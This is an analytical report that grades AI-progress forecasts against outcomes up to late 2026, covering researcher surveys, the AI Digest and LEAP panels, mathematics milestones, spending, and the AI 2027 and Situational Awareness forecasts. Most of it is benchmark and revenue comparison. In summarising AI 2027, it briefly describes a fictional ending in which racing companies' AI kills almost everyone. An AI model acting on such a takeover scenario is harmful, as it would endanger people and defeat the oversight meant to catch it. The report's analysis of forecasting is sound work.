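Alexander thinks the success of the 2016 survey was partly luck. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. If researchers had held firm views about dates, it would have moved only in response to new evidence, and if they had always placed tasks of a given difficulty the same number of years away, it would have moved by six years. Placing moderately hard tasks five to ten years away happened to work in 2016, but by 2022 many of those tasks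 were months away or already done.

An outcome outside people's 90% range is also less remarkable than it sounds, because people usually make such ranges too narrow. In late 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One was what percentage of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Respondents could enter a range as wide as 0 to 100, but Carlini (2025) found that no possible result would fall within more than half of their ranges.

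Some readers had given ranges entirely below the median contestant. By the time Carlini wrote, OpenAI's o3 model was already in the top 1% on a leading contest site. Many readers also considered zero a likely answer for the number of new mathematical theorems AI would prove. Carlini had not yet graded the answers, but the survey is a reason to pay more attention to the direction of errors than to how many results fall outside a stated range. In the 2022 researcher survey, all nine errors were in the same direction.

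### The AI Digest surveys

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran the survey that bears most directly on the strongest optimists. Half of the 421 respondents expected that by 2030 there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The research group Epoch AI published an analysis of the results, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

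| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
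| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some starting values include the scores of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, after some people had already answered.

The respondents, like *AI 2027*, expected faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. They predicted that the score would rise 16 points from o3's, but it rose nine, a pace ratio of about 0.56, or 0.78 if measured from the 55% that the earliest respondents saw. Many had argued that companies work hard on this benchmark and that scores rise quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI agrees with both arguments and is puzzled that the score did not come closer to 90%. The many models it tested had together solved 87% of the problems, though no single model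 had solved that many.

The revenue forecast missed in the opposite direction and by much more. The respondents expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, but it ended the year at almost twice their forecast. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Growing 3.4-fold from there would have given about $22 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Even with the corrected starting figure, the pace ratio for revenue on a logarithmic scale is about 1.3.

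These results complicate Patel's remark that AI had become impressive as fast as optimists predicted but useful only as fast as sceptics predicted. Coding scores rose more slowly than a group of optimists expected, while customers paid far more for AI than the same group expected. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since companies can buy AI in the hope that it will prove useful. But a forecaster who judged progress by SWE-bench alone would have wrongly concluded that revenue was also behind the group's predictions.

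The survey also comes close to the two-stage test described earlier, because Epoch AI divided the respondents by when they expected high-level machine intelligence and compared how well they had forecast 2025. Those who expected it by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate overall than everyone else's, but chance could easily explain the difference. If optimism about human-level AI came with a large bias in forecasts for the next year, this comparison should have shown some sign of it.

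Several of the strongest optimists also let AI Digest publish their names. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer, who works at AI Futures Project, came 10th of 413 ranked respondents. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, came 16th and 41st, so all three were in the top tenth. They gained on other respondents on the questions about Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and public concern, which rose less than most people expected. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. In each case, they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

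These ranks deserve some caution. Staff members chose whether to reveal their names, and people who did badly had less reason to do so. Their colleague Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he kept his own rank anonymous. A dozen or so questions over one year are also too few to separate skill from luck.

The respondents had volunteered after seeing the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter, and most of those who had worked in AI had done so for five years or less. Their median therefore cannot represent what AI researchers or the public expected. This selection is partly an advantage for the question about optimists, though, because Epoch AI thinks the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else. Revenue and the Cybench score both beat the respondents' median, so they probably also beat the expectations of most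 optimistic people elsewhere.

The choice of benchmarks also limits the conclusion. Organisers need tasks that a computer can grade, and companies compete to do well on them, so AI may improve faster on these tasks than on ordinary work. RE-Bench, for example, gives the model a tidy problem and quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge amounts of existing code and many projects at once. A group can therefore forecast RE-Bench almost perfectly and still be wrong about when AI will automate research. By contrast, the 2016 survey of researchers included folding laundry and Angry Birds, where progress was slow.

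AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it in January. Its questions don't resolve until 31 December, but some of the forecasts already seem to underestimate progress. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published separate predictions the same month. In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she says she expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March she considered that clearly too conservative.

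### The LEAP panel and the company leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel, usually called LEAP, every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its 339 experts as leading AI scientists, economists, policy experts and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. LEAP began in the summer of 2025, so few of its questions have reached their resolution dates, but some outcomes have already exceeded the forecasts.

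Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, expected faster progress than most of the panel on several questions, and his forecasts were often still too slow. In an October 2026 comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

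The panel's revenue forecasts were also too low. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Revenue is the one area where Todd thinks his own forecast may have been too high. His median for the leading companies at the end of the year was $225 billion.

He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then followed the new trend. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Steady progress tends to multiply a low score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, and a forecaster who expects 10% to become 12% will be much too low. Both errors would affect cautious forecasters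 more than optimists, who already expected the faster trend to continue.

The panel has since revised its views upward, but AI nearly reached one of its forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

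Superforecasters are no longer more cautious than the experts on every question. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at that reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in an earlier wave, the superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat their own score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028.

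Most of the panel still expects human-level AI much later than the strongest optimists do. The experts' median year for AGI, given that it arrives this century, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the panel with the leaders of AI companies, who have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. He also writes that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world will match LEAP's fastest scenario by 2030, but the question had asked participants to predict how the panel would judge the matter in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

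Of the forecasters in this record, the company leaders come closest to a group that people could have identified in advance as the strongest optimists. Todd found that they were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months, which corresponds to a pace ratio between 0.33 and 1. Progress was therefore faster than the median panellist predicted but generally slower than the company leaders predicted. However, Todd's rule is based on one person's reading of 18 months of public statements, and a ratio that holds for predictions six months ahead may not hold for a prediction of human-level AI in 2029.

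### Famous open problems in mathematics

The forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. Several groups had forecast when AI would prove important new results, and most of the forecasts used the Millennium Prize Problems as their standard. These are seven problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved one of them before 2026.

| Who and when | Milestone | Forecast |
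|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Theorems worthy of a top journal | Median 2066 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Theorems worthy of a top journal | Median 2037 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | An unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| Metaculus, question opened October 2024 | AI working alone solves a Millennium problem and a journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035; 26.5% before 2030 |
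| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 20% by 2030; 60% by 2040 |
| Fastest quarter of LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 81% by 2040 |

The first two rows come from Alexander, and the third comes from Todd, who cites an AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers. The Metaculus row comes from *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters. The median figures for the LEAP experts come from Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, and the figures for the fastest quarter come from Wladawsky-Berger.

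In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

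These results came about 28 years before the median forecast that AI researchers had made less than two years earlier. They also came before 2027, the earliest date in the LEAP question, which asked the panel for probabilities for 2027, 2030 and 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). The Metaculus question is stricter, since it requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Todd says formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, so two forecasts about the same problem can resolve years apart.

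The fastest quarter of LEAP's experts probably also expected success too late. An expert who gave an 81% chance of success by 2040, and thought the chance was the same every year, would have put it at about 10% a year and reached even odds only in about 2032. On the same assumption, even an expert who was 99% sure of success by 2040 would have reached even odds around the start of 2028. Experts did not have to spread their probability so evenly, and a few may have expected a breakthrough at once, but anyone who expected success in 2026 would have been much bolder than the 81% figure suggests.

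Some of the boldest forecasters were right. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted this progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and original discoveries.

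Cotra also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, despite doing so well on the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She graded her forecasts five months early in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), where she writes that a run of new theorems had convinced her the prediction had failed, but that on a closer look the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

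These results show that a milestone which experts considered decades away, and which most people would have called a test of originality, can arrive earlier than even fairly bold forecasts predicted. They don't imply that forecasts about robots or office work will be too late by as much, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, and a system can use such checks to learn from millions of attempts.

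### Progress per dollar

Higher spending is the main alternative explanation for why AI progressed faster than forecast. AI companies spent much more on training than many forecasters had assumed, so benchmark scores could exceed forecasts even if each dollar bought less progress than expected. Suppose forecasters think a score will rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in spending, and they expect spending to double. They will forecast a rise of about 3 points. If spending instead rises tenfold and the score rises by 8 points, the increase is almost three times what they forecast, but only 80% of what they would have expected from that much spending.

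Participants in the 2022 tournament expected too little spending on AI training. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with estimates from Epoch AI. For the most expensive training run by the end of 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, while Epoch AI estimated that $60 million was already realistic in 2023. The superforecasters' range for annual growth in spending was 6% to 11%, and Epoch AI's was 34% to 91%. Some participants argued that costs had stayed at about $10 million for years, or that companies would soon realize they were spending too much and cut back.

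Assumptions about spending and efficiency can change a forecast by decades. Epoch AI's model of when transformative AI would arrive gave a median year of 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, and 2065 with the superforecasters' figures for spending and efficiency. The largest single reason for the gap was the difference in spending growth.

But the tournament's participants also seem to have underestimated efficiency. The superforecasters expected better methods to reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 each year, while Epoch AI estimated a factor of 1.6 to 4.5. If Epoch AI was right, participants underestimated both how much companies would spend and how much each unit of computation would achieve. The comparison is imperfect, because the tournament's question covered image recognition, while Epoch AI's estimate also covered language.

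Steinhardt tried to explain the second year's gains on his benchmarks. For MMLU, he attributed them mainly to larger models, which fits the objection about money. On MATH, his earlier reasoning implied that a larger and better-trained model should add about 6 points, but the score rose by 18. He thought much of the rest came from training the model to write out its solutions step by step, which costs little.

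Whether to correct for spending depends on the purpose of the forecast. Someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do a job needs to predict spending too, and companies spend more when earlier models do well. Failing to predict an investment boom is therefore part of the forecaster's error. The correction is more relevant to the claim that each layer of AI was harder than its enthusiasts expected, since a harder layer can still meet its deadline if companies spend far more on it than planned.

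Correcting for the unexpected spending boom also helps the cautious forecasters more than the optimists. The tournament participants who forecast high spending did so because they expected rapid scaling to continue, so they have less to correct for. But spending cannot keep multiplying forever, and a forecaster who predicted too little progress only because of the boom could turn out to be about right once it ends.

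## Detailed fast-progress forecasts, graded against events

Several of the strongest optimists have written long accounts of how they expect AI to develop, with dates, so readers can check each prediction against events.

The most detailed fast-progress forecast is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. They have graded it twice. In February 2026 they estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and by the summer their estimate was about 75%. These grades cover only the early part of the scenario, which is mostly about better products, bigger datacentres and growing revenue. The scenario sets the automation of AI research and everything after it in 2027 or later, so those predictions can't be graded yet.

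### What AI 2027 predicted

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever American company is ahead. In 2025, AI companies sell assistants that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, but few people use them. Coding agents matter more, and OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up its own research. By early 2026, as Lifland explained on AXRP, the company's software research moves 1.5 times as fast with AI as with people alone.

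In early 2027 AI takes over almost all of OpenBrain's coding, and China steals a copy of the model. Each AI then helps build a better one, and by the end of the year AI is far better than the best people at every intellectual task. The takeoff is the period from automated coding to this "superintelligence". The story has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down for a few months and the leading American AI turns out to be safe.

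Most of the outcomes in the table below come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Todd made the revenue comparison for September 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) covers China.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
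| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

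The scenario's largest numerical errors go in opposite directions. The SWE-bench score rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, while revenue in September 2026 was about 70% above the scenario's figure. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, a level Anthropic passed months early.

AI Futures Project also judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule, but these deserve less weight. Some described things that were already true, such as companies training models to follow a written specification, which the group calls an easy prediction. Others were vague enough that people could dispute whether they had come true. For example, the scenario had OpenBrain finishing a model called Agent-1 in late 2025, and the group graded most of its claims about the model as accurate. A reader commenting at AI Futures Project pointed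 out that, according to the group's own graph, Agent-1 should be able to do tasks that take a person between a week and a month, which no released model could do.

Outside checks in 2025 disagreed for a similar reason. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) found only two concrete numbers in the chapter on mid-2025, both benchmark scores. It criticised a tracker that claimed "100% accuracy" after counting predictions that were obvious, very general or already true. That autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that progress was only about one month behind. The scenario predicted a score of 65% by mid-2025 on OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks. AI missed that date but scored 72.6% by the end of the year, so this delay was at most about six months.

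### How the authors calculate the pace

Each numerical prediction gets a pace ratio. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out at the start of April 2025. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later, and OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives a ratio of 0.42. The published figure was 0.44, and a few days' difference in the dates would explain the gap.

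They put revenue and valuation in one category, which averaged 0.80, so revenue must have scored about 1.16. A single item's score can also change quickly. Valuation went from less than half the scenario's pace to almost full pace within a few months. By spring 2026, private markets valued the leading companies at about $1 trillion, close to the scenario's figure for April.

The February grade covered 15 numerical predictions and used data up to the end of 2025. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which items they included and how they averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast.

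Taken at face value, the two grades imply that progress accelerated. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered about 5.9 months of the scenario. At 75%, the sixteen and a half months to mid-August 2026 covered about 12.4. The 7.5 months between those two dates would therefore have covered about 6.5 months of the scenario, which is 87% of its pace.

But the two gradings did not use the same predictions. The August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and some compute predictions for late 2025. It also split the estimate of AI's effect on research into one for public models and one for internal models. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from these changes.

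### From a pace to a date

Dividing the number of months between April 2025 and an event in the scenario by the pace ratio gives the event's adjusted date, in months after publication. The scenario's takeoff spans 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% speed, it would begin after 32 months (21/0.65) and end after 51 (33/0.65), or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would begin after 28 months and end after 44.

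| Pace ratio | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.60 | March 2028 | November 2029 |

The increase from 65% to 75% therefore brings the start forward by about four months and the end by about seven. Even at 60%, superintelligence would arrive before 2030, earlier than almost every group in the surveys expected human-level AI, so a scenario that runs well behind schedule can still be much more accurate than a cautious forecast.

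This calculation assumes a constant pace, which the authors doubt will hold. Companies cannot keep increasing their computing power and research staff as fast as they have been. In February, allowing for this slowdown moved the projected takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI that speeds up research would make it earlier.

The calculation also stretches the takeoff from 12 months to about 18 at 65% speed. Slow progress in 2025 wouldn't obviously slow a process that depends on AI doing the research. But Lifland said on AXRP that if automated coding comes late, the later steps would probably take longer too, because the delay would be a sign that a given amount of computing and research produces less capability than expected.

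### How much the grade depends on the grader

Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grade were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace ratio is 75% and the median is 84%. The February grade instead averages within each category and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%. It argues that computing power is less important than the other categories because the main uncertainty is how much capability it produces, and benchmarks and revenue measure capability more directly.

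This is a reasonable argument, and it lowered their own score. But the choice moves the forecast start of the takeoff by almost a year, from May 2027 at a ratio of 84% to April 2028 at 58%. Even in the category they trusted less, one item is uncertain. Their best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computation than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while the scenario had OpenBrain training one with 200 times as much as GPT-4. Companies keep such figures secret, so the guess could easily be wrong.

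Small decisions about a benchmark can matter as much. The ratio of 0.19 for SWE-bench Verified (2.5 points out of 13) is based on a score of 74.5% from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% when allowed to make several attempts in parallel and submit the most promising one. Counting that result would raise the ratio to 0.63.

### The corrected time-horizon graph

One of the most important measures in the forecast is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. METR measures it on software tasks. At an 80% success rate, progress by the end of 2025 was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the forecast's April 2025 model, in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the originally published graph contained an error and showed a faster path, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that.

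The corrected path is a better test of the forecasting model, but the uncorrected one is fairer for judging what readers saw in 2025. AI Futures Project says the ratio would have fallen between the two figures if it had used its newer model for the predictions.

The favourable figure probably won't last. The corrected path curves sharply upwards and reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's published figure in May was about three hours. To reach 120 hours, the horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months, or about once every six weeks. In October Todd thought six hours by the end of the year was on track, a twentieth of the scenario's figure. METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough, so the final measurement may be imprecise.

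A comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is less favorable to the scenario. It uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on the length of real internal research tasks their models complete with 80% success. The scenario's time horizon was 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

Most of that gap exists because ordinary work is harder for AI than benchmarks. Naam also estimated what the same models would score on METR's tasks, and those estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. So on the kind of task used for its forecast, the scenario was too high by a factor of about three (111/33 and 114/41). The larger gap on ordinary work is still a problem for the scenario, because its plot requires AI to do that work.

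### The revised estimate of uplift

Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. In the scenario, AI makes software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Uplift was the worst category in the February grade, with a pace ratio of about 0.17, mostly because the authors revised their estimate of the starting point. After the scenario was published, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the authors concluded that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than they thought. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year.

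Suppose, for example, that forecasters estimate in April that uplift is 1.2 and predict 1.4 for December. They later revise the April estimate to 1.05 and put the December figure at 1.2. By the revised estimates, uplift rose by 0.15, three quarters of the increase they predicted. But measured from their original April estimate, it didn't rise at all, so the pace ratio is zero.

Kokotajlo has argued that the low score is misleading because uplift grew about as fast as predicted, but from a lower base. In a comment at AI Futures Project, the group called its own grade "arguably" too harsh. This is a good defence of the predicted rate of growth, but uplift that starts lower still reaches any given level later. The data are also poor. When Anthropic surveyed its staff, the median respondent said AI doubled their coding speed, but people in the METR trial overestimated their speedup, and coding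 is only part of research.

The largest error in the August grade was on public concern about AI, which the authors expected to rise but which stayed flat in the survey they used. A reader objected that public awareness doesn't change how fast AI advances. One author agreed that they perhaps should have left the category out, which would have raised the overall pace.

### Whether a fast scenario is a prediction

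The authors' median forecasts were later than 2027, so they expected slower progress than the scenario depicts. Critics and defenders disagree about whether it is still fair to count a pace below 1 against them.

The introduction calls the scenario the authors' "best guess" and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". According to Lifland, they tried to choose the most likely course for the most important things, such as the timing and the government's involvement, and filled in the details knowing that each was improbable. He recalled, for example, giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story. The scenario's speed is therefore a prediction, although it represents the authors' modal (single most likely) view.

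*Comments on "AI 2027"* accepts that precise stories attract attention and make errors easy to find, but says there is no reason to present only one story if its writers think it unlikely. The critic thinks precision matters especially here because spending on AI research cannot keep growing at its current rate. If superhuman coders need even slightly more progress than the scenario assumes, funding could run out before they arrive, delaying them by much more than a few months.

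Comparing progress with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own median forecasts avoids some of this argument. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten. If that means mid-2028, and the scenario puts the explosion in mid-2027, his median implied about 69% of the scenario's speed (27 months divided by 39). Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario's date was March 2027, so his median implied about 37%. A pace of 65% to 75% was therefore close to what Kokotajlo expected and almost twice what Lifland expected.

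This comparison gives Lifland's caution too little credit, because someone with a late median can expect fast progress in 2025 and still think that AI will stall in 2028. But the comparison does show that "65% of the scenario's speed" was not a disappointment by the authors' own standards.

### How Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their dates

Kokotajlo's stated median date for human-level AI has moved both earlier and later. The strongest optimists' record would support the middle version of the claim if they had just pushed their dates later each time a year passed without human-level AI.

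| Date of statement | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | | Human-level AI |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | | Human-level AI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | | Human-level AI |
| 2024 | 2027 | Mid-2030s | Human-level AI or the takeoff |
| April 2025 | 2028 | About 2031 | Human-level AI or the takeoff |
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated Coder |
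| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder |

The last three rows use an easier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It would normally arrive before human-level AI, so Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to late 2029 was a larger delay than the table shows.

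Between 2018 and 2022 his date moved about 43 years earlier, so by his later standards he had been much too pessimistic. It moved later during 2024 and 2025, which fits the claim, and then earlier again. In February he expected the takeoff to last about a year, and adding that to his August date puts superintelligence in late 2028, roughly what he had forecast when *AI 2027* came out sixteen months earlier. Lifland also ended up close to where he started, since his April 2025 median of 2030 was for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone.

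AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. METR had released a new version of its tests and results for new models, and time horizons were growing faster than AI Futures Project had thought. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier. A third or more of his revision may therefore have come from his impression of one model.

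By August the group had found two other ways to estimate the date, based on revenue and on coding uplift. The uplift method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If it doubled every 3.5 months, as an adjusted reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, the date would be November 2027.

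Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue versions of the full model gave almost the same date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group admits that it could have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing the inputs, although its members mostly avoided looking at the results while they chose. Kokotajlo also moved his date a month earlier because of the 75% grade for *AI 2027*, so his new forecast depends partly on his own grading of the previous one.

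The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. The group had not previously been clear about this, though some members had already assumed it, so the newest dates are slightly less comparable with the older ones. The forecasts also remained very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. In November the group moved its forecasts earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

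### What 2026 Looks Like

*AI 2027* attracted attention partly because Kokotajlo had written a successful forecast before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published the blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", which described AI's progress year by year. It anticipated that models would work through problems in written steps, that companies would use more computation while a model answers a question, and that a training run would cost $100 million. It also predicted that the US would restrict exports of AI chips.

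Astral Codex Ten lists three errors in Kokotajlo's forecast. He expected the export restrictions in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in late 2022. It took about 15 months instead of the nearly four years he expected, a pace ratio of about 3. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not occur. Diplomacy was the only listed error about when AI would gain an ability, and he predicted it too late, even though he already expected faster progress than most people did.

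These grades come from friendly judges. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, whose website also calls the earlier post "surprisingly successful" but says it got many things wrong. Kokotajlo's supporters also chose the post as evidence after it had turned out well, so Denrell and Fang's warning about successful bold forecasts applies. His good result in the AI Digest survey is better evidence of skill, because he entered it in advance alongside hundreds of others.

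### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that it was "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. His argument rested on two trends, growth in the computing power used for training and improvements in algorithms. He expected each to contribute about a 3.2-fold gain a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year.

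| Prediction | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at much knowledge work | 2025 or 2026 | Roughly on schedule |
| Computing power and algorithms improve tenfold a year in total | Continuing | Roughly right |
| Investment accelerates towards $1 trillion | Later in the 2020s | Ahead of schedule |
| Openly available models fall far behind | No fixed date | Wrong by mid-2026 |
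| AI can do an AI researcher's job | 2027 | Unexpired |
| The US government starts its own project to build human-level AI | 2027 or 2028 | Unexpired |
| Intelligence explosion | 2027 to 2029 | Unexpired |

Outsiders graded these forecasts. Nathan Delisle checked the figures for computing power and algorithms after one year and found the pace "roughly supported", although individual models were up to about three times above or below the trend. Jamie Harris evaluated a wider range of claims in March 2026 and found that models had met the benchmark predictions, but that the leap in ability had felt less sudden than Aschenbrenner described.

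Such a grade can go out of date quickly, as happened with the revenue prediction. Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by around 2026. In March, Harris's most generous estimate was $60 billion, which looked like a clear shortfall. But in July, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion. If the figure has to come from a single company, the prediction was still too optimistic in September, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

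His clearest mistake was predicting that open models, which anyone can download, would fall behind because American companies would keep their best methods secret. By mid-2026, open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were only about three to six months behind the best American ones by some estimates. This weakens his argument that the United States could gain a lasting advantage by protecting its companies' secrets. It isn't evidence of slower progress, since more companies had near-leading models than he expected.

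### Anthropic's and Amodei's dated predictions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code at some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged late that year that this had not come true, but called the situation "somewhat complicated". At Anthropic, AI probably wrote most of the code that engineers added to the company's products and research software. The prediction failed more clearly if it was about the software industry as a whole.

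Amodei also said that by about March 2026 "we may be in a world" in which AI writes essentially all code. That date has passed too, but the forecast is hard to prove wrong because he said only that this may happen.

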